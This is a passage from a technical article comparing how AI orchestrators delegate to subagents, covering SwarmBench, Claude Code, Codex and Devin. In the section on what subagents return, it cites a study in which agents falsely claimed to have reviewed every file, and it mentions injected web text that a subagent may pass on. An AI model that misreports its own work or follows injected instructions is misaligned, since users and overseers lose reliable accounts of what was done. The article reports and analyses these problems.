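|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 83.0 | 57.1 | 44.0 | 31.6 |
| Downloading the right files | 87.8 | 36.5 | 34.3 | 40.1 |
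| Questions about many documents | 48.8 | 22.5 | 40.4 | 16.1 |
| Reviewing a scientific paper | 77.2 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 65.4 |
| Finding the cause of a software failure | 10.0 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Treasure hunt | 10.3 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Writing a survey article | 48.2 | 40.7 | 40.5 | 26.2 |
| Filling a table from the web | 38.7 | 12.1 | 19.1 | 7.0 |
| Average | 50.5 | 32.8 | 33.1 | 23.8 |

Filling a table from the web is the task closest to what research products do. On it, the best of the six small models scored 8.1 alone, while GPT-5.4 scored 38.7 by directing them. Dividing this kind of work can clearly help, but how much depends heavily on which model divides it.

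Delegation can also make the result worse. On the download task, Haiku scored 40.1 alone and 34.3 as an orchestrator. The task requires an average of 11 files, each saved in an exact location, and the simulated websites are full of drafts, previews and outdated copies with similar names. A lone agent has the full instructions in its context window, whereas a subagent may receive only an instruction to fetch a certain report. This might explain the drop, but Gao and colleagues don't report how many errors came from incomplete briefs.

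Kimi K2.5 came ninth on average among SwarmBench's ten orchestrators, even though Moonshot had trained it to run swarms. It did well on the software failures and the treasure hunt, where it came second to GPT-5.4, but scored only 12.1 on filling tables from the web. It ran more subagents at once than any other model but didn't save the most time. SwarmBench used a different harness and different subagents from Moonshot's product, so it doesn't test that product. But the result is a reason to doubt that orchestration skill carries over easily from the system in which a model learned it.

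The treasure hunt requires the most coordination. The orchestrator commands helpers on a nine-by-nine map that is hidden at first. Fast scouts find keys and open chests, and slow carriers bring the chests back to base. Everything the helpers discover goes into a shared record. GPT-5.4 still recovered only about a tenth of the treasure by value, and no other model did better. Each discovery changes what the other helpers should do, so the orchestrator has to keep checking the record and writing new briefs.

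SwarmBench also compares a swarm with a single agent on the same average budget, which Anthropic's evaluation of Research did not do. Gao and colleagues gave Haiku, working alone, as many dollars on average as a Haiku-led swarm and let it keep revising its answer until the money ran out. Its score for survey articles rose from 26.2 to 31.3, but the swarm scored 40.5. The swarm also did better on the document questions and on filling tables from the web, but not on software failures. The extra spending therefore accounts for only part of the swarm's advantage. Some of the rest may come from the other models the swarm could use, and repeated revision may be a poor way for a single agent to spend money.

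#### Grading the delegation

Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade each orchestrator's work separately from the correctness of its answer. The model gave scores from 0 to 100 for splitting the task, delegating it, and combining the results. A good delegated task had to be "concrete, bounded, and actionable". The grader's instructions also list typical failures, such as a role as vague as "check this", a subtask too broad for one helper, and helpers with overlapping work. Two of the three subagents in Anthropic's semiconductor case would have failed because their work overlapped.

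GPT-5.4 did best overall. Delegation scores were lower on the paper reviews, the software failures and the treasure hunt, as the designers expected. The models consistently scored lower on combining results than on splitting or delegating. The paper charts these scores without stating the values in the text, so it's hard to judge how large the differences are. To check the grader, one person scored 50 runs of each task. Their delegation scores correlated with the grader's at 0.77, which is high enough to compare groups of runs but leaves plenty of room for error on any single run.

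A larger problem is that the grader isn't instructed to check whether the subagent received the background it needed. The steel tubing brief was concrete, bounded and actionable, so a grader could give it full marks even though it omitted the rule against paying in advance. The delegation score also combines the quality of the brief with the choice of model and the number of helpers, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the brief was bad.

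#### What an orchestrator needs to know

In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues gave orchestrators notes from earlier runs, containing general plans for dividing each kind of task, short practical tips, and a description of how each subagent model had performed. With all three, GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on software failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 on survey articles. Its score on filling tables rose by about 3 points, and its score on document questions barely changed. The earlier runs were on SwarmBench itself, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with its tasks.

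Removing the descriptions of the subagent models reduced the scores more than removing either the plans or the tips. An orchestrator apparently benefits from a description of the model that will do the work, as well as of the work itself. It has no experience of its subagents to draw on unless someone records it.

The notes carried over better between models than between tasks. GPT-5.4's notes helped four other orchestrators in 14 of 16 cases. Haiku's score for filling tables from the web rose from 19.1 to 23.6 with notes from earlier table-filling runs, but fell to 11.4 with notes from the document questions.

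## Claude Code and Codex: what a coding subagent is told

A coding subagent can find out much more for itself than a research subagent can, because it works on the same project as the orchestrator and can open the files, run the program and see what breaks. The brief matters most for what isn't in the files, such as what the user asked for, what the orchestrator has already tried, and why it rejected an obvious fix.

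Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent and Codex is OpenAI's. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 coding agents, including Codex, from early 2026. It excludes Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it only as a compiled program. The details of Claude Code below therefore come mostly from Anthropic's documentation, as of the second half of November 2026.

The dates matter because the product changes quickly. Soldani (2026) checked his *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against the documentation on 12 November and found that Anthropic had added 41 pages and removed 29 since his first edition in August. He mostly didn't check the book against the running product, so his review is weak evidence that Claude Code behaves as documented.

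### The delegation call in Claude Code

The orchestrator starts a subagent by calling a tool named Agent and writes the brief in its `prompt` field. Anthropic describes this field as the only content the orchestrator passes to a fresh subagent. The tool has no separate fields for the four elements that Anthropic's Research system requires in a brief, so its format doesn't ensure that the orchestrator includes them.

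The orchestrator can also choose a type of subagent. The main built-in types are Explore, which searches code and has no editing tools; Plan, which studies code before the orchestrator proposes a change; and a general-purpose type, which is the default. When the orchestrator starts Explore, it specifies whether the search should be quick, medium or very thorough. The call has no more direct way to state a subtask's size, such as a number of tool calls.

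Developers can define their own subagent types in a short file. The file contains a description, which the orchestrator uses to decide when to delegate, and a system prompt, which loads only when the subagent runs. A security reviewer's system prompt might list ten things to check in every file, so that the brief only has to name the files. But the orchestrator writes the brief without the system prompt in its context window, so the two may conflict.

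By default, a subagent can start subagents of its own, up to three layers below the main conversation, and up to 20 subagents can run at once. A session has no limit on the total number of subagents. For jobs that need dozens or hundreds of agents, Anthropic recommends a workflow, in which a script coordinates the agents from outside the conversation.

### What the subagent has when it starts

The table shows the main things each type of subagent receives, according to Anthropic's documentation of 29 November 2026. CLAUDE.md files are text files in which developers write standing instructions for a project.

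| | General-purpose or custom | Explore or Plan | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Its own | Its own | The orchestrator's |
| CLAUDE.md files | Yes, though a custom type can omit most of them | No | Yes |
| Conversation with the user | No | No | Yes |
| Contents of files already read | No | No | Yes |

A fresh subagent may have to reread a file the orchestrator just opened. It also lacks the skills (reusable sets of instructions) the orchestrator has loaded and the notes Claude Code saves automatically between conversations.

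Claude Code starts Explore and Plan without the CLAUDE.md files to keep the two subagents fast and cheap. Anthropic reasons that the orchestrator still has the project's rules when it reads the results, so most rules don't need to reach the subagent. The orchestrator can apply a code-formatting rule afterwards, but a rule such as "ignore the `vendor/` directory", which usually holds other people's code, has to reach the subagent. If Explore includes that directory when it counts how often the project uses a function, the orchestrator receives only the total and can't use the rule to correct it. Anthropic advises users to restate such rules when they ask Claude to delegate.

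### What comes back

As in Research, only the subagent's final message reaches the orchestrator. The main reason to use a subagent for running tests or reading logs is that this saves space in the orchestrator's context. Anthropic's page on subagents gives no token figures for the saving. In the customer support example from its general guide, a subagent reduces the tokens that a small lookup adds to the orchestrator's context by at least 95%. A search through dozens of files should save far more tokens.

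Claude Code also labels the message as a subagent's output and adds a note that any instructions or claims of approval in it do not carry the user's authority. A subagent may have read a web page containing text written to manipulate an agent, and could copy that text into its report.

When a general-purpose or custom subagent finishes, the orchestrator receives an ID it can use to send a follow-up question. The subagent then resumes with its full history. In the steel tubing example, the orchestrator could ask whether any of the prices had conditions, and the subagent could answer without repeating the search. The orchestrator can also correct a subagent while it is running, which Anthropic's Research system couldn't do in 2025.

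Explore and Plan, the subagent types that start with the least context, don't return an ID, so the orchestrator can't question them afterwards. A fresh subagent also can't ask the user anything, because Claude Code removes the tool for doing so.

The final message may also misstate what the subagent did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared their reports with their traces. In 67.9% of runs, the agent hadn't looked at every file, and in about half of those runs it explicitly claimed that it had. The reports were addressed to users, but an orchestrator is in a similar position because it receives a subagent's message without the trace. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without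 verifying them". A return format that asks the subagent to list the files it read would help only if the list were accurate.

### Forks are now on by default

A fork in Claude Code copies the orchestrator's system prompt, tools and model along with the conversation. Anthropic recommends forks when a fresh subagent would need too much background to be useful, or when the user wants to try several approaches from the same starting point.

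By default, Claude Code has let the orchestrator start forks since version 2.1.232 in interactive terminal sessions, and since version 2.1.302 more generally. Going by the version numbers Soldani recorded, the terminal default changed by 23 August 2026 and the general one between 26 August and 12 November. The orchestrator still has to choose a fork, and if it doesn't specify a type, it gets a fresh general-purpose subagent.

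Anthropic says a fork costs less than a fresh subagent for tasks that need the same context, even though the fork starts with a long conversation in its window. This is because a model provider can store its processing of a text and reuse it when another request begins with exactly the same text. A fork's first request begins with the orchestrator's conversation, so the provider can reuse its processing of that conversation.

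Forks can also spoil an independent review. If the orchestrator has spent an hour building a case that a design is safe and then starts a fork to check it, the fork begins with every argument for the design in its context window. Soldani warns that a casually created subagent may inherit the conversation it was supposed to audit. The reviewer should instead be a fresh subagent, with a brief that leaves out the orchestrator's reasoning. The brief should still include the requirements, because without them the subagent may reject a design for failing to do something the user never wanted.

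### A bug investigation, briefed twice

In another invented example, a developer has been working on an online shop with Claude Code when a test of the discount codes fails. The orchestrator could write a one-line brief: "Find out why the discount test fails." Or it could write this:

> Find out why `test_ten_percent_code` in `tests/test_checkout.py` fails. The error is "expected 90.00, got 81.00". The user has confirmed that 90.00 is correct, so don't change the test. Start with `shop/cart.py` and `shop/discounts.py`, which both adjust the total. We are keeping the discount step in `cart.py` because the mobile app, which is in another repository, still relies on it. Don't edit any files. Return the cause in one or two sentences, the file and line that prove it, and the smallest fix. If you can't prove the cause, say so and list what you ruled out.

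Anthropic tells developers to include the file paths, error messages and decisions that the subagent needs. The longer brief, at just under 100 words, has all of these and a return format.

| Addition | What the subagent might do without it |
|---|---|
| File paths | Search the project for the test and for every place that changes the total |
| Error message | Run the test to see the error, if it has permission to run commands |
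| 90.00 is correct | Guess whether the program or the test is wrong |
| Keep the step in `cart.py` | Recommend deleting it, which would break the mobile app |
| No edits | Change the program before the user has agreed to a fix |
| Return format | Send back a long account of its search, or a cause with no proof |

The paths and the error message mostly save time, because a subagent could recover both with a few tool calls. The exact numbers are also a strong clue to the cause. Ten per cent off 100 is 90, and ten per cent off 90 is 81, so the program is probably applying the discount twice.

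The two decisions, however, exist only in the conversation. No matter how carefully the subagent searches the project, it won't learn that the mobile app needs the step in `cart.py`. With the one-line brief, it could diagnose the bug correctly and then recommend the wrong fix. The orchestrator might notice, since the decision is still in its own context window, but only if the subagent clearly reports which step the fix removes.

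How much the brief has to contain depends on the type of subagent. If the developer had written the rule about the mobile app in CLAUDE.md, a general-purpose subagent would have it automatically, but Explore would still need it in the brief. A fork could work from the one-line brief because it would have the whole conversation, including any mistakes the orchestrator had made. A fresh subagent would also get those mistakes if its brief stated them as facts, which is a good reason to say who confirmed the 90.00.

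The orchestrator probably shouldn't delegate this job. By the time it can write the longer brief, it has narrowed the problem to two files, and it could probably read both faster than a subagent could do the job. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests delegating when a task involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent pieces, and advises against it for quick fixes. It would have been better to delegate earlier, by asking a subagent to list every place in the project that changes an order's total. That request is easy to state and its answer is a short list, but finding the answer may take a lot of reading.

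### Codex and other coding agents

Codex gives its orchestrator tools for managing subagents. According to Rombaut, `spawn_agent` starts a subagent, `send_input` sends it more text, `wait` waits for its results, and `resume_agent` and `close_agent` reopen and close it. The model decides what to delegate, when to delegate it and when to collect the results.

With these tools, the orchestrator doesn't have to put everything in the first message. It could start a subagent on the discount bug, learn from the user a minute later that the mobile app needs the old step, and pass that on. Claude Code's messages allow this too. In both products, the orchestrator still has to realise that the new fact matters to a subagent whose work it can't see.

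Codex has a configurable depth limit. A subagent at the limit loses the delegation tools, so it has to do its work itself. Claude Code does much the same with its three layers.

Five of the 13 agents in Rombaut's study let the model start subagents explicitly, each in a different way. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a `task` tool that starts a subagent in a build, plan, explore or general role. The harness limits what each role can do, so by default an explore subagent can't use the file-editing tools, even if its brief calls for a fix. Cline, which runs inside a code editor, has two simpler tools, `new_task` and `use_subagents`. Google's Gemini CLI gives each subagent a deadline. A subagent that runs out of time gets one last turn to report what it has found, since it might otherwise return nothing.

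LangChain makes deepagents, a framework for building agents of this kind. Its standard prompt, as of April 2026, tells the orchestrator to give each subagent a clear role, instructions and the expected output. The list omits background and past decisions, so an orchestrator could follow it exactly and still leave out the rule about the mobile app.

The deepagents prompt also advises against delegating trivial tasks, which it defines as a few tool calls or a simple lookup. Like Anthropic's ten files, this is a minimum size for a subtask, not a maximum. Builders of coding agents apparently worry more about subtasks too small to justify writing a brief than about ones that are too big. Ought's experiments instead favored small subtasks, giving workers minutes or even seconds for each.

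### A rule against passing on the whole job

A subagent that can delegate may hand its entire brief to another subagent. If each subagent does the same, the result is a chain of agents that do no work. This can happen even when every brief is clear and complete, because the error is in the size of the subtask, which is as large as the task the delegating agent received.

Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, describe a rule in Volt, a coding agent they built on OpenCode, that bars subagents from handing off their entire task. To start another subagent, a subagent must fill in two extra fields, one for the work it is handing over (`delegated_scope`) and one for the work it will still do itself (`kept_work`). If it can't name any work it is keeping, the harness rejects the call and instructs it to do the work directly.

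A subagent investigating the discount bug could delegate listing every function that changes the total, then work out for itself which one is at fault. It couldn't delegate "find out why the discount test fails", because that would leave it no work of its own.

The rule doesn't apply to the main agent, which has no agent above it to pass on the same job. It also doesn't apply to read-only exploring agents, which can't start subagents, or to an agent that is splitting its work into two or more parallel tasks.

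Ehrlich and Blackman claim that the rule guarantees that delegation will end even without a depth limit. That seems too strong, because a subagent could write "check the result" as the work it will keep and pass on everything else, and the next could do the same. Their argument requires each agent to keep a meaningful share, but the two fields contain only the model's own account of what it is keeping. They saw no runaway delegation in their tests, but they don't report a test without the rule, so we can't tell how often the rule prevented it. A depth limit like Claude Code's does guarantee that delegation ends, although three agents might pass along the same brief before the last one starts work. The two methods could easily be combined.

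Volt also has a tool for much smaller subtasks, `llm_map`, which applies one prompt separately to every item in a list. Each item gets a single model call with no access to tools or the other items. The harness checks each answer against a required format and, if the format is wrong, sends the error back for correction.

Ehrlich and Blackman tested Volt on part of OOLONG, a benchmark that can require a system to classify thousands of short questions and count those in each category. Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3, with the same models available to both. Ehrlich and Blackman were testing their own product, and they excluded tasks on which a model had recognised the data. With those tasks included, Volt averaged 74.3 and Claude Code 72.0. Claude Code scored slightly higher on the shortest inputs, which fit easily in one context window.

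This is very close to what Ought had in mind, because a model can classify one question without knowing the others or what the totals are for. One short prompt works for thousands of subtasks. The discount bug can't be divided this way, because nobody can tell that a line of code is wrong without knowing what the other lines do.

### How often models delegate without being asked

Two studies from 2026 counted how often coding agents used subagents when the task neither required nor forbade them. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents difficult questions about large codebases, and answering them often required running the program as well as reading its code. Smyth and colleagues used the file reviews described above.

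| Study | Model | Harness | Runs with a subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 96.5% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 98.9% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 1.1% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini CLI | 0.3% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 61% |
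| Smyth and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 44% |
| Smyth and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 74% |
| Smyth and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 74% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 53% |
| Smyth and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 45% |

Claude and Gemini differed enormously on the codebase questions, but each company's models ran in that company's own harness, so the cause could be either the models or the harness. The file reviews suggest that the harness matters a lot, because the last four models in the table, which come from other companies, delegated about as often as the Claude models or more often when they ran in Claude Code. This evidence is only suggestive without runs of the same models in another harness.

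According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, so Claude Code adds an instruction to its system prompt that Opus 5 should not start subagents unless asked. This instruction probably explains most of the behaviour that Smyth and colleagues note, which is that Opus 5 appears not to use subagents unless someone asks it to. A developer who uses Opus 5 with a custom system prompt doesn't get that instruction and may see far more delegation.

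A high rate of delegation doesn't necessarily mean that the orchestrator is dividing the work. Sonnet 4.6 used a subagent in nearly every run but averaged only 1.21 per run, so it must usually have started just one. A single subagent can keep a long search out of the orchestrator's context window, but it can't save time by searching in parallel. Opus 4.6 averaged 2.64, which fits better with splitting a question into parts. In the file reviews, all the files fit within each model's context window, so lack of space doesn't explain why some models delegated.

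These counts don't show how long the briefs were, because a run counts as delegation whether the orchestrator wrote four words or four hundred. Anthropic picked the semiconductor briefs from its Research system to make a point, so they aren't evidence of what is typical. Researchers could measure the length of briefs fairly easily, because each brief is part of the tool call and appears in the trace. Developers could also check the briefs from their own projects, since Claude Code keeps subagent transcripts for 30 days by default.

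## Devin: from one agent to managers and children

Cognition's coding agent, Devin, works on a virtual machine in the cloud, so a developer can give it a task and come back later for the result. In September 2024, Cognition introduced MultiDevin, in which one manager gave tasks to up to ten worker Devins (Cognition, 2024). In June 2025, Cognition co-founder Walden Yan argued against building multi-agent systems, and in April 2026 he described some that the company was using.

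Maginative's *Cognition Labs' Devin gets Major Upgrades* describes MultiDevin as useful for repeated, isolated tasks such as migrations. Yan was worried about tasks whose parts have to fit together, so MultiDevin conflicts with his concern less than it appears to.

### The Flappy Bird argument

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of an orchestrator that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player taps to keep a bird flying between green pipes. The orchestrator asks one subagent to build "a moving game background with green pipes and hit boxes" (the areas where contact counts as a collision) and another to build "a bird that you can move up and down". The first subagent makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original.

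Neither brief mentions Flappy Bird. Super Mario Bros. also has green pipes, so the first subagent's guess was reasonable. A bird controlled with an up key and a down key would meet the second brief exactly.

Yan argues that copying the user's original request into both briefs isn't enough, because in a real product the user has probably exchanged several messages with the orchestrator, which has probably also used tools to decide how to split the job. Any of this can change what a subtask means. For example, the user may have mentioned earlier that the game is for a smartwatch, or the orchestrator may have opened the project and found that it measures height from the top of the screen. The request "build a Flappy Bird clone" doesn't include either fact. Yan's first principle is therefore to share context, and to share full traces instead of individual messages.

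Even with the orchestrator's full trace, the two subagents may draw the bird and background in different styles, because each chooses a style without seeing the other's choice. This leads to the second principle: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." A subagent that draws a bird also decides how thick the outlines are and how many colours to use, even if nobody asked it to.

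Yan recommends ruling out by default any design that violates either principle. The simplest design that satisfies both is a single agent that does everything in sequence. If the job outgrows its context window, another model can compress the history into the key details, events and decisions. Cognition trained a small model to do this, and Yan warns that it is hard to get right. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, he also suggests having subagents work one after another, each with full knowledge of what the previous one did.

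Yan's post has no measurements, and he admits that his Flappy Bird example may seem contrived. But he also gives a real example of a very small subtask. In 2024, many coding products, including Devin, had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, a single model more often decided on the edit and made it in one step.

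### What a longer brief could fix

| Failure | Would a longer brief fix it? |
|---|---|
| The background looks like Super Mario Bros. | Yes, by naming the game |
| The bird moves wrongly | Yes, by describing how a tap should move it |
| A subagent doesn't know the game is for a smartwatch | Yes, if the orchestrator realises that this matters |
| The bird and background have different styles | Yes, if the orchestrator chooses a style first |
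| A subagent makes a choice that nobody foresaw | No |

A fork would also solve the smartwatch problem, but it wouldn't fix the clash of styles, because the conversation contains no decision about style for the fork to copy. The orchestrator would have to choose a style and put a small interface contract in both briefs, giving that style, the bird's size and the way both parts measure height.

Some choices only come up during the work. The subagent building the bird might find that the game is unplayable unless the gaps between the pipes are wider, but the other subagent controls the gaps. The first would have to tell the second, or one agent would have to build both.

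*The Specification Gap* (2026) measured a similar distinction by comparing one agent with two agents that each wrote part of the same code from incomplete specifications. The single agent did much better. It had some setup code that the pair lacked, which accounted for 11 to 15 percentage points of the gap. Coordination accounted for another 16 to 20 points, and this penalty remained when both agents had the same setup information. Adding the setup code to the brief would therefore have closed less than half of the gap. A final agent with the full specification could merge the two parts and match the single agent's performance.

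Letting the agents talk to each other may not solve the problem either. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents working in parallel, describes cases in which one agent clearly explained what it was doing and its partner carried on as if that work weren't happening. It also warns that a merge can be "conflict-free yet still embed incompatible assumptions". If one subagent measures height from the top of the screen and another from the bottom, their code may merge without warning, and the bird will hit pipes that are drawn somewhere else.

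Conflicting decisions can also build up over time. In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, Yan describes experiments in which Cognition tried to build entire products with AI-written code, merging it automatically without review. This worked for about two weeks. By then, changing the colour of a button could mean finding ten slightly different versions of it.

### One agent writes and others advise

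In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) keeps both principles but no longer advises against all multi-agent systems. He still sees little real use of swarms in which many agents write code in parallel. In his experience, multi-agent systems work when one agent does the writing and the others contribute intelligence. He sets aside the well-known projects in which many agents built a compiler or a web browser, because most software lacks the simple test of success that those projects had.

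Subagents that only search the web or read code were already common, as Anthropic's post, published the day after Yan's first, also showed. Yan considers them closer to tool calls than to real collaborators. He describes three more ambitious arrangements, which differ widely in how much context the agents pass on.

| Helper | What it starts with | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The changed code, with none of the coder's conversation | Possible bugs |
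| Adviser | A fork of the working agent's full context | Advice on what to do next |
| Child Devin | A brief and its own virtual machine | A finished piece of work |

The third arrangement doesn't fit Yan's summary very well, because several child Devins can write code at the same time. This can work if their pieces of the task are separate enough, which was also the idea behind MultiDevin.

### A reviewer with a clean context

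Devin Review checks pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Yan reports that it finds an average of two bugs in each pull request written by Devin, and that about 58% of these are severe, such as logic errors or security vulnerabilities. The coder and reviewer go back and forth, sometimes for several rounds, so most bugs are gone before a human looks at the code.

Cognition found that this works best when the reviewer starts with none of the coder's context. Yan gives two main reasons. First, the reviewer can question things that the coder accepted. If the user asked for an insecure login method, the coder may build it, but a reviewer that doesn't know about the request will probably object. Second, builders see models perform worse when their context windows are full, and the reviewer avoids this by starting with only the changes and looking up whatever else it needs.

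However, the reviewer lacks the coder's context, so it may report a deliberate choice as a bug. After the review, the coder therefore filters the reports using what it knows about the user's instructions. Without this step, the two agents could keep repeating the same disagreement or undo something the user wanted.

Yan gives no results for a reviewer that shares the coder's context, so his figures suggest that a second look finds bugs, but not that a clean context finds more. He also doesn't report how many of the bugs were false alarms, and nobody appears to have replicated the results.

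#### Independent tests

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the effect of context more directly. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions. The F1 score combines the share of errors a reviewer found with the share of its reports that were correct.

| Review | Context | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
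| Fresh session | Only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | The full conversation | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The finished work and the original prompt | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The full conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically reliable. An earlier version of the paper claimed that a clean context beat all three alternatives, but Song found that two of those advantages came from a single run. Song also excluded another run whose records were unverifiable. Reviews from fresh sessions were in English and the rest were in Korean, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The study supports using a fresh session for a second review, but it doesn't show that a fresh reviewer beats a coder that checks its own work once.

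*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models were worse at telling correct code from incorrect code when they rated it as their own earlier output (scoring 0.89 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect) than when they rated it in a fresh context (0.99). This supports using a separate reviewer, but it is also a reason to worry about Devin's filter, because the coder decides which criticisms of its own code to accept.

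A separate reviewer can also make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reviewers received only a programming problem and a draft solution, and returned a final program without running any code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
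| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts but broke many of Claude's. The reviewer's ability clearly matters as well as its context. The experiment didn't test a reviewer with the writer's full context. Devin's arrangement may be safer because the coder can reject a bad suggestion.

At least one other company uses clean-context review in production. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a system at GA technologies that starts three types of reviewer without the orchestrator's conversation history.

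### An adviser with the full context

Cognition also tried having a cheap model do most of the work and consult an expensive one on difficult problems. It paired its own fast model, SWE-1.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a role Yan calls the "smart friend". This reverses the usual direction of delegation, because the weaker model writes the brief. It has to detect when it needs help and work out what to request.

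Cognition gave the adviser a fork of the weaker model's full context, which made the brief less important. It also encouraged broad questions such as "what should I do?", because a narrow question limits the adviser to problems the weaker model has already identified. The adviser can also raise issues outside the question.

A fork contains only what the weaker model has seen, though. If the weaker model never opened an important file, the adviser hasn't read it either, and Yan says advisers often make up theories about what such a file contains. The adviser should instead tell the weaker model to read the file and ask again.

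The reviewer and adviser need different amounts of context. The reviewer judges a finished change and can find much of what it needs in the code. The adviser recommends the next step, which depends on what the user wants and what the agent has already tried, and much of that is only in the conversation.

SWE-1.5 was too weak for the arrangement even with a full fork, because it was poor at judging when to ask for help and what to ask. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did better, but not well enough for Cognition. The best results came from pairing strong Claude and GPT models that could consult each other on what each did best. Yan reports "real gains" from this but gives no figures.

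Cognition has since put the stronger model in charge. AI Engineer's *The State of Model Routing* (2026) describes Devin Fusion, in which that model plans and supervises while a cheaper "sidekick" carries out the work. The sidekick keeps its context between subtasks, so the supervisor doesn't have to explain the project again each time. The supervisor usually receives only file names and a summary of the sidekick's work, a deliberate departure from Yan's first principle of sharing full traces. Cognition limits what it shares because paying for several models to read the same file could cancel out the savings.

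Cognition reports that Fusion scored 63.2 on the FrontierCode benchmark at $1.43 per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 63.6 at $2.68. If these figures are accurate, sharing less context reduces quality very little on those tasks.

### Managers and child Devins

Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a manager that splits a large job among child Devins. Each child has its own virtual machine, command line and browser, and can test its work before reporting back. Suggested subtasks include testing one page of an application, checking one service for security problems, and updating one batch of components. Cognition gives no token or tool-call counts, but these subtasks can be much larger than a web search, and most are easy to separate.

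The manager can send a child new instructions partway through and read its full trace. Cognition also gave Devins a tool for messaging any other Devin, but this created "a really chaotic world", according to Latent Space. The most practical arrangement was still one manager with relatively isolated children.

Yan wants managers to handle bigger jobs, such as a feature that takes ten pull requests or a week of work. He reports three faults that Cognition had to work on, but doesn't say how common they were or how much the fixes helped.

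Managers write instructions as if they shared state with their children, but they don't. For example, a manager might add a function on its own machine and then tell a child to "use the new helper function". The child starts on a different machine, where that function may not exist, so it could waste time searching or write its own version. The manager needs to save the function somewhere the child can access and include its location in the instructions.

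One child's discoveries also fail to reach the others. Suppose three children are connecting a shop to a payment service, and one finds that the service counts in cents instead of euros. The other two need to know, or they may charge customers a hundredth of the right price. The first child could message the manager, which could warn the others, but Yan says models don't do this by default because their training hasn't required it. A longer brief couldn't have included the discovery, but it could have told each child to report anything that might affect the others. Yan still lists this as an open problem.

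### When a brief prescribes too much

The third fault is that managers write overly prescriptive briefs. Yan says that managers trained on small delegations do this by default, and that it backfires when the manager lacks detailed context on the code.

Suppose an online shop shows Japanese prices as ¥1,200.00, although the yen has no decimals. The project has a settings file that controls the decimals for every currency, and the entry for yen is wrong. The manager hasn't read the pricing code and tells a child to add a rounding function to `checkout.py`. The child might fix the checkout page but leave the same error in emails and invoices, and the shop would then have two sets of rounding rules. If the manager had described only the problem, the child would probably have found the settings file.

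A wrong detail in a brief can do as much harm as a missing one. If the brief doesn't say which file to change, the child has to look for it and may find the right one, but it has less reason to look if the brief names the wrong file. The child may also be unable to tell whether the instruction came from the user, who has authority over the project, or was the manager's guess. The manager may then approve the result because it matches the original plan.

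A better brief would include what the child can't find out for itself and leave the method open. For example:

> Customers paying in yen see prices such as ¥1,200.00. Remove the decimals everywhere the shop displays a price in yen. The user has confirmed that stored prices must not change, because the accounting system reads them. I haven't read the pricing code. `checkout.py` may be a useful place to start, but find the cause and choose the fix yourself. Another Devin is rewriting the invoice template, so tell me about any change needed there instead of making it.

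This brief is longer than the bad one but prescribes less. It separates the user's decision from the manager's guess, and its last sentence prevents a conflict with another child.

This is in tension with the Flappy Bird example, where the orchestrator needed to make more decisions in advance. One way to reconcile the two is for the manager to fix how the pieces fit together and let each child decide how to build its own. Swyx, the host of Latent Space, similarly recommends that software teams set firm contracts between modules and let people do what they like inside each module. The manager still has to know the code well enough to put those boundaries in the right places.

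## A compiler, a browser and the Bun port

The longer brief for the failing discount test quoted its error message, "expected 90.00, got 81.00", but a subagent could have run the test and seen the message itself. In three large coding projects from 2026, the builders had agents learn much of what to do from tests, shared files and existing code.

All the figures below come from the builders.

| | C compiler | Web browser | Bun port |
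|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | Hundreds | About 64 |
| Running time | Two weeks | About a week | 11 days |
| Code | 100,000 lines | Over a million lines written | Over a million lines added |
| How an agent got its task | Chose it | Took one that a planner had written | Received it from a script |

Before the Bun port, Yan objected that most software lacks the simple test of success that projects like the compiler and the browser have. His objection fits some of the three projects much better than others.

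### Sixteen agents and no orchestrator

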